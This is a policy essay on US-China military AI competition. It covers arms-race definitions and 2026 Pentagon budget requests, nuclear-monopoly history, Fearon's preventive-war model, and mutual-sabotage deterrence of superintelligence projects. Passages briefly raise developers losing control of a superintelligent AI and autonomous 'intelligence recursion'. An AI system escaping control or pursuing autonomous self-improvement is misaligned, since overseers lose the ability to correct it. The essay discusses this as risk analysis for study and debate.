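The players were unusual too. Most sessions took place in Britain, the United States or online, so Europeans and Americans often played Chinese leaders. Many players worked on AI or were training to do so, and five sessions were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. Such players may have been more cautious than ordinary officials, which would make their refusal to delay more striking. But they may also have launched the AI because it made a better end to the game than more testing would, and because they faced no real consequences.

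The game applies best to a contest for a single, overwhelming prize, and less to better targeting software or cheaper drones, which a rival can respond to the following year.

### Is military AI an arms race?

Scharre argued in 2021 that this competition was not an arms race, although many people who want governments to slow down and many who want them to speed up call it one. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which limits the term to rivals of roughly comparable strength whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. Military budgets normally grew by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grew by more than 10 per cent, and sometimes by 20 or 25.

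Scharre thought the United States and China met the strength and rivalry conditions for an arms race, but not the spending condition. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion of AI research and development in the American defence budget for 2020, or 0.7 per cent of the total. Scharre also shared the common objection that AI is too general a technology for the term "arms race". CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* adds that the leading companies compete for revenue and market share and do not build weapons. That is true of most of their business, but military targeting systems now use their models, so commercial competition also improves what armed forces can buy.

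Proposed spending has since grown much larger. In April 2026 the Department of War asked Congress for $102.5 billion for autonomy and AI, about 7 per cent of its total request (*Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview*, 2026).

| Purpose | Request, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Drones, defences against them, and support | 53.6 |
| Government AI infrastructure, mainly computing | 46.0 |
| "AI-enabled deterrence", details classified | 2.4 |
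| Extra money for the AI strategy's Pace-Setting Projects | 0.5 |

The last three items total $48.9 billion, almost ten times the 2020 figure. The comparison is rough because the earlier estimate covered research and development, whereas most of the new money would go to computing. *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the budget of one office that tests autonomous systems with American commandos would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. The total defence request was 42 per cent larger than the current year's budget, far above Wallace's threshold.

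Congress seems unlikely to pay for all of the $102.5 billion, which is part of a $350 billion package that the administration wants to pass separately from the ordinary defence budget. Trump and Hegseth were still pressing for the package in mid-November, but *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) described the full request as a long shot. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said a package of that size was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). Senators instead proposed moving nearly $69 billion of it into an ordinary bill of $1.1 trillion. That bill would be roughly 4 per cent larger than this year's defence budget, though the two totals may not cover exactly the same spending. Of the two proposals, only the administration's looks like an arms race on Wallace's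 test.

Total spending can also hide a race. The Senate's bill gives priority to drones, among other things, and the money for them may have to come from other programmes. In June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that without the extra money the department would consider how many "exquisite weapons" to sacrifice for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). A country that moved $50 billion from ships and aircraft to drones would be arming quickly in a new field while its total budget stayed the same.

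Wallace's definition also requires a rival doing the same thing for the same reason. China publishes no comparable breakdown of its spending on military AI. Its announced defence budget rose by 7.2 per cent in 2025, which is below the threshold, though many outside analysts think the official figure is too low. Rivalry with China only partly explains American spending. The Pentagon says its drone programme draws on lessons from recent wars, and Rogers wanted extra money mainly to fill the gap left by operations in Iran and Venezuela.

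"Arms race" is therefore a plausible description of what the Pentagon has asked for, especially in drones, but the public figures do not establish that the United States and China are in one. Safety could decline even without an arms race, because a military can skip tests without spending more, and may even save money by doing so. Scharre thought that states could start a "race to the bottom" on safety while their budgets grew at a normal rate, and advised governments not to talk of an AI arms race in case their rivals took it as a reason to cut corners.

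He was also worried about a race in speed. If one side lets machines decide faster than people can, the other may feel it has to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. Both could end up with less control over their forces and no advantage over each other. Similarly, automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes in financial markets, and regulators respond by halting trading until people can catch up. Rival states have no regulator, so they would have to agree on any such pause themselves.

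## Why a clear leader might steady the competition

A clear leader might make military AI less dangerous, partly because a state that is far enough ahead can slow down without asking its rivals to do the same. A leader could also publish rules that others adopt, deter attacks, and pass its safeguards on to its allies.

Jacob Stokes, Paul Scharre and Josh Wallin of CNAS made a large part of this argument in *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*, published in Breaking Defense in November 2025. They wanted the Trump administration to seek superiority in military AI and also lead in setting the rules for it. That meant helping allies field compatible systems, promoting global standards, and working with China where the two countries' interests overlap. Trump had just met Xi in South Korea and planned to visit China the following April. The three thought Beijing wanted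 to talk because it enters the AI age as a great power, after having little diplomatic weight in the early United Nations or in Cold War arms control. In January 2026 the administration instead put speed first, and it has suspended work on the American declaration.

### Time to test

A larger lead leaves more time for safety testing. Suppose an army has a seven-month lead in AI models over a rival that does no testing. The army could test each new model for three months and still field it four months before the rival. With a one-month lead, the same testing would put it two months behind.

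Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that there was no real conflict between fearing a race and supporting export controls on chips. He worried about the United States and China being equally matched.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main American advantage is a roughly nine-to-one lead in computing power, not a few months' lead in research. As AI improves, computing power increasingly provides speed and labour, because it can run more AI researchers and experiments in parallel, and more AI workers in the economy or, if necessary, the armed forces. A country with that advantage could slow down for the sake of safety and still stay ahead. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* assumes a similar tenfold advantage and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would change the race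 by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent.

Parrack considers several ways this could go wrong. Export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. China might also pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate. If four companies split the nine American units equally and China put its one unit into a single project, each American company would have little more than twice as much as the Chinese project.

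A leader may also choose not to use its lead to improve safety. When the heads of rival AI companies called for restraint in September 2026, Martin wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that their competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. American companies compete with each other as well as with China, and a national lead does not widen the gaps between those companies.

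A government can avoid this problem by slowing all its companies at once, which is a smaller sacrifice if the country is well ahead. The Pentagon could do this for the systems it buys by requiring the same long tests from every supplier. But it would need a lead longer than the tests, and it would have to know that it had one. It did not know this in the missile race with the Soviet Union.

### Rules that others can read

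A leading state's published rule could serve as a focal point for governments that cannot negotiate a treaty. The economist Thomas Schelling used this term for a solution that people converge on because each expects the others to choose it. When he asked people where they would meet someone in New York if they could not agree on a place beforehand, many chose Grand Central Station.

Simple rules make the best focal points. Everyone can understand a rule that only humans decide to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is too vague to be a focal point. Stokes and colleagues made the nuclear rule their first aim for talks with China. They wanted Trump and Xi to extend the existing American-Chinese understanding on nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers, and to have officials work out how to implement and verify it. France and Britain had already made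 similar statements.

Published doctrine could also help a rival interpret what it sees in a crisis. Suppose American doctrine required armed drones to turn back whenever they lost contact with their operators, and China had watched them do so in exercises. A Chinese captain who had just jammed a drone's radio link would then have reason to wait before shooting it down.

Sceptics rightly reply that a government can publish one doctrine and follow another, or rewrite the text when it becomes inconvenient. But a public doctrine still constrains a government somewhat, because officers train by it and allies plan around it, and revising it gives rivals some warning. The more serious limit is that a clear doctrine can alarm rivals, as a published plan to strike first would. To reassure a rival through doctrine, the leader has to commit to restraint that the rival can observe, or that the leader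 could not abandon without harming its own interests.

### Deterring attacks and discouraging competition

A strong state may deter others from attacking it. It may also persuade them that competing is pointless, which is much harder. To deter an invasion of Taiwan, the United States needs China to doubt that it would win quickly. Discouraging China from developing military AI at all would require convincing it that catching up was hopeless or not worth the money.

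In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what it means to lead in AI, including in which capabilities, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model does not obviously produce military domination, since manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also matter. Bauschard also asks how China would react if the United States did gain an overwhelming advantage.

These questions cast more doubt on whether a clear lead discourages competition than on whether it deters aggression. American aircraft carriers, for example, pushed rivals to compete through submarines and anti-ship missiles. Bauschard accepts that democracies should be strong enough to deter aggression, which does not require domination.

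Superiority in software is also hard to show. A program that finds hidden missile launchers can deter a rival only if the rival believes it works, but any demonstration may help the rival hide its launchers better. And a state that expects to catch up within a year has little reason to give up, so a lead would have to be large, visible and lasting to discourage competition.

### Safeguards that come with the product

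An ally that buys American targeting software also adopts the approval steps built into it. Stokes and colleagues want the United States to spread its safeguards to allies deliberately. Japan, South Korea, Australia and NATO members are already investing heavily in military AI. Washington could share models with them, agree on technical standards and testing methods, align policies on AI in weapons, and write operational concepts together. It would first have to change regulations that keep it from sharing technology even with close allies. It should also help allies protect their systems against hacking and deception.

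This could affect relations between the great powers as well as within the alliance. If a Japanese system fired on a Chinese patrol aircraft by mistake, the United States could face a crisis with China, because it has promised to defend Japan.

Governments that dislike the safeguards can buy elsewhere, as Jordan and the United Arab Emirates did when the United States refused them armed drones. But leaving a shared command network would hurt an ally more than changing drone suppliers, because the ally would lose access to American intelligence and find it harder to fight alongside American forces. The argument therefore holds for close allies as long as no other seller offers anything comparable, but it is much weaker for a government that only wants to buy a weapon.

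### If the leader leaves the rules to others

Stokes and colleagues describe a "race to set the rules", and think that foundations laid now could influence how armies use AI for decades. If the United States does not take part, a rival with looser standards might write the rules. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in American leadership, argues similarly about AI in general that democracies must lead in developing and deploying it, and that the leading countries can shape the rules.

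This view has some support, given how narrowly China defines the autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable. But no Chinese standard has replaced the American one since Washington stepped back, and China did not endorse the latest summit text either. Chinese attitudes may also be changing, at least outside the armed forces. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue.

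The argument also assumes that the leader's rules would be stricter than its rival's and that the leader would follow them. If both assumptions hold, the argument is a reason for the United States to negotiate, whether or not it has the best technology.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. No state is likely to gain as clear a lead in military AI, so the argument that a clear leader steadies competition is more likely to hold for those years than for AI.

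The American atomic monopoly was less overwhelming than it sounds. The United States had two bombs in 1945, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to Avey's *The Soviet Union versus the United States*. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and in 1948 a team of 39 needed almost two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a practice attack after taking over Strategic Air Command that year, not one crew hit its target. The Soviet army had about 175 divisions, while the West could muster roughly ten in Europe. In May 1949 a committee set up by the American chiefs of staff reported that atomic attacks on 70 cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*.

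Forecasts of how long the US nuclear monopoly would last varied widely. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned in September 1944 that the lead would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The CIA expected the first Soviet bomb several years later than it came. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* notes that the Soviet test surprised even people who had predicted it fairly well.

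### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, the United States offered to give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons. A State Department report that March, drafted mainly by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. This would simplify inspection, because anyone else doing such work would be breaking the rules. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would have them all if the agreement collapsed.

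Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented an altered version to the UN on 14 June 1946. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) gives the speech in full. The authority would own or manage dangerous activities, license and inspect the rest, and have free access to every country. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. Control would arrive in stages, and the United States would wait until the controls were working and the punishments were in place before it stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had and handed over its knowledge.

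The order of these steps favoured the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that an early step was a survey of Soviet resources, which would have revealed secrets while the Americans gave up very little. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because Washington could have withdrawn halfway through, losing almost nothing.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days later. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then set up a system of control. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), called the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and said the basic issue was inspection. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet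 Union was building a bomb.

The Soviet government had several reasons to refuse Baruch's terms. Without a veto, it could have faced punishment by a body where it was heavily outnumbered. Foreign inspectors would have had access to a very secretive country. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, also condemned the plan as a way of preserving the American monopoly. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, but he wanted it placed within the Security Council system.

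When the UN commission voted at the end of December, ten members supported a report based largely on the American proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The talks continued without result until November 1949.

Different terms might not have saved the negotiations. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb two weeks after Hiroshima, and Gromyko later felt certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 the American administration had lost hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. OSTI, a US Department of Energy office, adds that Washington was reluctant to surrender the bomb because it was rapidly demobilising its other forces while Soviet troops remained in Europe.

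Hatz describes how writers on AI have used this history. In one of the works under review, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage. That seems right, and it is awkward for anyone who wants the United States both to seek superiority and to write the rules.

### What the monopoly prevented

The American nuclear monopoly failed to discourage competition. After Hiroshima, Stalin told his scientists, "Build the bomb—it will remove the great danger from ..." The Soviet Union had just lost tens of millions of people and much of its industry, but it still funded the project. Ending the American lead became more urgent for Stalin as that lead looked more impressive.

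The monopoly also did not stop the Soviet Union from confronting the United States. In June 1948 Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and waterways between western Germany and the western sectors of Berlin. Stalin wanted to stop the Western powers from creating a West German state, and was willing to take a risk over it even though only the United States had the bomb.

But Stalin ran the blockade cautiously. Soviet forces did not seriously interfere with the Western aircraft supplying the city, although jamming their radar might have been enough to ruin the airlift. Soviet officials kept working with Western officials at the centre that managed the air routes, and goods continued to reach West Berlin from the Soviet zone. The Soviet army made no preparations for an immediate war, and in 1949 Stalin lifted the blockade without getting what he wanted.

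Avey attributes this restraint partly to fear of the American bomb, and finds the same pattern in earlier Soviet retreats over Iran and Turkey. But Avey concedes there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered a nuclear response when making their decisions about Berlin. Other possible explanations for their caution include exhaustion after the war and an American economy still more than twice the size of theirs.

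Holloway thinks the bomb made Moscow more careful about war but less willing to compromise, because Stalin feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, the Americans hoped the Soviet side would be more flexible but found it more stubborn. On this view, the American monopoly made a major war less likely but worsened everyday relations. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, is more skeptical of the bomb's usefulness, calling it "an unusable weapon" for influencing how power shifted after the war. Communist governments took control of much of eastern Europe during the monopoly, and the United States did not use the bomb to stop them.

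The timing of the Korean War fits Avey's argument but doesn't settle the matter. In September 1949 the Soviet leadership told Kim Il Sung not to invade South Korea, and in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet nuclear test, Stalin told Kim he was willing to help. But the Soviet Union had only just made enough plutonium for its third bomb, and Holloway thinks the communist victory in China mattered more than the bomb.

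Holloway's reading fits the evidence best because it explains both the blockade and Stalin's caution in running it. It implies that a lead can reduce the danger of deliberate war while speeding up an arms race.

In this period, the United States also showed some restraint as a leader with no close rival. It built bombs slowly at first, and Truman kept them out of military hands in peacetime. But the size of the stockpile was so secret that few American officials knew it, and Stalin was unlikely to be reassured by restraint he couldn't see. The historian Gentile also describes how some American planners were drawn to preventive war.

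The record with allies is mixed. Holloway believes the bomb gave the Americans the confidence to promise to defend western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949. Yet the United States did not share its nuclear safeguards with Britain, its closest partner in the wartime project. In April 1946 Truman limited cooperation to basic science, and a law passed that year ruled out the practical help Britain wanted. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

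The comparison with nuclear technology has limits. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies develop most AI, that AI is less secret than nuclear technology was, and that its progress is harder to verify. A state with a secure second-strike capability gains little from more warheads, but there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. Most of these differences make it harder for a leader in AI to stay ahead, prove its restraint or persuade a rival to stop competing.

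### If the leader spends its lead on speed

The first argument fails if a leader uses its whole lead to field systems sooner, because that leaves no time for extra testing. Computing power partly solves this problem, since a country with nine times as much as its rival can run many automated tests at once. It might then move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, as Amodei asked democracies to do in January 2026, according to Semafor. However, more computing power will not shorten a sea trial or the months that officers need to learn when to distrust a system.

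A leader that rushes to field military AI may deter deliberate attack as well as a careful one, provided that its rival believes its weapons work. But visible haste suggests that the leader expects an enormous advantage, which gives the rival a reason to hurry as well.

The effect on allies could reverse. They would still adopt American procedures with American software, but those procedures would now include short tests and frequent updates. Smaller armies would have fewer engineers to notice what the tests missed. The argument about looser rivals would also weaken, because it would no longer be clear whose standards were looser.

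Published rules would help only where they do not slow the leader down. Keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons is one such rule, because it delays nothing the Pentagon is trying to accelerate. Even a leader that is moving fast could adopt the proposal by Stokes and colleagues to extend that rule to the other nuclear powers.

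## Why a lead can provoke preventive action and riskier nuclear postures

A leading state that tests its systems carefully and publishes restrained rules can still frighten its rivals, because it may behave differently once it is further ahead. A rival that expects to be much weaker in a few years may prefer to take preventive action while it still can. It may also keep its nuclear forces ready to fire at shorter notice, in case the leading state learns how to destroy them.

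### Promises a stronger state cannot make

War is destructive, so two rivals can usually find some division of what they are disputing that both prefer to a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) argued that one reason rational governments sometimes fail to reach such a deal is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's bargain once it can demand a better one, because no world government can enforce the promise. Its rival may then launch a preventive attack, striking now because it expects to be weaker later.

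A simple version of Fearon's model shows when this happens. States A and B share something worth 1 in every period, such as influence over a region. If they fight, the winner keeps all of it permanently. B's chance of winning is *p* today but will fall to *p* − *d* in the next period and stay there, because A is pulling ahead. War reduces B's payoff by *c* in every period, and B values each period at δ times the one before. A gain of 1 in every period is therefore worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ).

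If B fights today, it can expect

(*p* − *c*)/(1 − δ).

If B waits, A can offer it at most the whole prize today, which is worth 1. From the next period on, A will be stronger and will offer only just enough to keep B from fighting, which is *p* − *d* − *c* per period. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δ(*p* − *d* − *c*)/(1 − δ).

B attacks if fighting is worth more than waiting. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and simplifying gives

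δ*d* > (1 − δ)(1 − *p* + *c*).

With δ = 0.9, *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.06, so B attacks if *d*, the expected fall in its chance of victory, is more than about 0.07. If B expects that chance to fall from 50 to 40 per cent, fighting is worth 4 and waiting is worth at most 3.7. If B expects it to fall only to 45 per cent, waiting can be worth up to 4.15, so A can offer B enough to prevent an attack.

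The war is wasteful even when B has good reason to start it. If A's costs are the same as B's, fighting is worth 4 to each of them, out of a total of 10. A permanent deal worth 4.5 to B and 5.5 to A would leave both better off. B turns this down because A would reopen the deal as soon as A was stronger. B can do so without misjudging A's strength or thinking A aggressive. As Fearon points out, B fears the peace it would have to accept later, not necessarily an attack.

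The speed of a power shift matters as much as its size. B attacks if its chance of victory falls by 0.3 in a single period, but if the same fall is spread over six periods, at 0.05 each, A can compensate B at every step. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the general rule that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides together save by staying at peace.

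Powell's version of the model also gives the declining state more bargaining leverage, because that state makes the offers and keeps the savings from avoiding war. With equivalent numbers, its chance of victory would have to fall by a third, instead of 0.07, before it attacked. A weaker state can therefore tolerate a much larger rival's lead if it expects to keep a fair share of the benefits of peace.

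The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every great-power war from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing power, but they also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down over Serbia. Fearon concludes that the preventive motive made German leaders more willing to risk war, but doubts that it caused the war by itself.

A leading state can also expect to decline, which helps explain why preventive war appealed to some American planners when only the United States had nuclear weapons. A short American lead in AI could make both countries fear decline, if China expected the lead to grow and the United States expected to lose it.

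Nuclear weapons raise *c*. B can always give in instead of fighting, so it will never start a war that costs more than surrender. In the example above, once war costs B more than 0.4 per period, no decline is steep enough to make an attack worthwhile. A nuclear war would cost far more than that, so a preventive attack on a nuclear-armed leader makes sense only if the attacker expects to keep the war limited.

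### Deterrence by sabotage

Sabotage is one way to keep an attack limited. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that major powers will threaten to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument is about this future technology and hardly applies to software that ranks targets faster, which rivals can copy or counter.

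*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could invent and field new weapons faster than anyone else, and might find a way to escape nuclear retaliation. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use this power peacefully, so they would try to stop the project first. They could probably stop it, because the data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few fragile links.

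*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip factories. It adds that an arrangement based on mutual sabotage is stable only if each side can see and sabotage what the other is doing.

In the preventive-war model, sabotage would cancel *d*. If B's chance of victory is about to fall by 0.1, preventing the fall saves B 0.1 per period from the next period on, or 0.9 in total, so B should accept some risk of retaliation to prevent it. Because A knows this, it has less reason to start a project that B will sabotage.

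Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens sabotage before a rival's AI project is finished. MAIM therefore doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike, and the threat works even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development by force. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so its experience is a poor guide to what would follow an attack on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia.

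### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans want their government to reach superintelligence first through a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for such a race is self-defeating. It accepts, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, China and Russia would regard an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it, perhaps with conventional or cyber weapons in the hope of avoiding nuclear war.

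The United States could escape this danger if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, but then it would have no one to race. It could try to hide the project, but the electricity, chips and researchers it needed would probably reveal it. Rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety. Rivals could also erase the American lead by stealing the model, and if the United States prevented that, force would be their main remaining option.

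Winning might also be dangerous. The developers could lose control of the AI, or the few people who controlled it could gain enough power to overturn American democracy. For this reason Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as it believes the other will too. In the game they describe, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. (Their printed table swaps two of these values, but the text makes the intended game clear.)

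The payoffs have the same order as in the earlier example of two neighbours buying targeting software, but mutual restraint is worth far more, so restraint is better whenever a state sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back. This requires very little trust, but the result depends on valuing a solo victory at only 2. If victory were worth 9, the chance would have to exceed 50 per cent, and if it were worth more than 10, each state would race whatever the other did. Supporters of a crash programme would value an American victory much higher than 2, because they think the United States could control the AI and keep its democracy. A payoff table cannot settle whether they are right, because that depends on AI safety and American politics.

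*The Manhattan Trap* itself gives a case where building an AI system is the rational choice. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a system it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States considers a Chinese success as bad as losing control, it will build.

### Would sabotage steady the race?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary, argues, among other objections to MAIM, that the threat would not deter, because a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear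 weapons.

Their most serious objection is that each side would watch the other with suspicion "verging on paranoia" and might attack because of a mistake. Software in a data centre is as hard to see from outside as software in a headquarters. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes.

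Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race creates these dangers, which would exist without MAIM. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI laboratories, and military hackers would prepare attacks on them with little encouragement. MAIM would bring some order to this hostility through agreed steps of escalation, talks about red lines and, eventually, inspections. Even a rival that refused to stop would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow the project down.

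Their point about the race is fair. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes racing, also concludes that the risk of escalation rises both in an unrestrained race and under deterrence by sabotage. But a declared policy of sabotage could still add to that risk by committing a government to act on evidence it would otherwise have considered too weak.

The main red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. They accept that the line is imprecise but argue that deterrence can work anyway. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified the threshold, and no rival has tested it. The analogy is weak because everyone would notice if the power grid failed, whereas a laboratory could hand over its research to AI without any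 outward sign.

Critics also disagree with them about how quickly power would shift. Hendrycks and Khoja report David Abecassis's objection that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond, and answer that most projections allow months or years. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that either country could pull decisively ahead when the two were only months apart, and Wildeford makes the case against sabotage in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Sabotage is most useful if the shift takes longer than weeks but less than many years. In a shift of weeks, a rival has to attack early and on suspicion, while over many years the leader has time to make concessions, and Powell's condition for war may never be met.

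Some states also lack the means to carry out threats of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

Fearon questions the premise behind these arguments in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A defender can disconnect its nuclear command from outside networks, choose its methods of attack at random, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities if missile defences become too good. A disarming strike is also a single, enormously complicated operation that the attacker cannot rehearse under real conditions. A state that could still destroy some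 of its enemy's cities would remain dangerous to invade, even without advanced AI.

If Fearon is right, *d* is small where it matters most, and a nuclear-armed state has little reason for preventive attack. His argument is the strongest answer to both MAIM and the crash programme, but it is more convincing on whether a disarming strike would work than on whether a frightened government would know that it wouldn't. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if the strike was technically infeasible.

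Two other contributors disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far anyone else has got, and suggests that a fast, transparent race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it rewards cutting corners. The preventive-war model supports Brundage's view, since sudden shifts are harder to bargain over, but it assumes that both sides have full information, so it leaves out the uncertainty that worries Kreps. Her argument also depends on transparency, and a government that thinks it is racing for its survival has good reason to keep its progress secret.

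Mazarr proposes almost the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and would disperse, hide and defend their own, so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down. Mazarr's plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many uneven steps, with no moment at which one side can impose its will. If progress is sudden, protection could backfire. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that hardening a project against sabotage can look like a drastic escalation, and a rival that can no longer stop a project quietly may consider violence.

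### How AI could unsettle nuclear forces

A rival that would never bomb a data centre might still change its nuclear posture. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes the main ways AI could cause such a change and gives reasons to doubt each one.

Better tracking is the most direct threat. Countries protect some of their nuclear missiles by driving them around on lorries and others by hiding them in submarines. Drones could watch the roads for longer than crewed aircraft, and algorithms could combine their video with other intelligence almost immediately. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines heading for the open ocean. The US Office of Naval Research has already tried to use machine learning to track submarines better than people can.

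An attacker that finds a missile launcher must also pass its location to a weapon and hit it before it moves. A lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can be 25 kilometres away after half an hour. The attacker also has to do this to nearly every launcher at once, because a single surviving missile could destroy a city. If it has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and the attempts are independent, its chance of destroying them all is only about 8 per cent. Even at 99 per cent per launcher, it is about 60 per cent.

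Submarines are even harder to track. Horowitz notes that small underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly through water, so continuous tracking would need advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as in AI. These obstacles should discourage an attacker, but they may not reassure the defender, which has to guess how good the attacker's sensors are and how much risk the attacker will take.

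Faster conventional war could also lead states to adopt riskier nuclear postures. If AI helps one side destroy headquarters and radars within hours, the other side's leaders may fear losing control of their nuclear forces before they can decide anything. They might adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack and before any warhead lands, or authorize local commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz replies that nuclear planners already prepare for conventional wars that go badly and leave little time. But this is less reassuring where conventional and nuclear forces share a command network, because an attack meant only to win the conventional war could look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

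Automated warning could cause a war by mistake. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. That system did not use machine learning, but a modern replacement that did might have a similar fault. Engineers would have to train it on simulated attacks, and an enemy or a third party might feed it false signals. The officer on duty might also trust it more than Petrov trusted his.

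A warning of a massive nuclear missile attack is far more likely to be false than true, even from a very good system, so officers have reason to doubt it. No country has ever suffered such an attack, while a system that gave a false alarm on one day in 10,000 would do so about once every 27 years. But software that recognised a launch sooner would give people more time to check the warning. Horowitz doubts that armed forces would remove those people, because they want their weapons to work and know that algorithms can fail.

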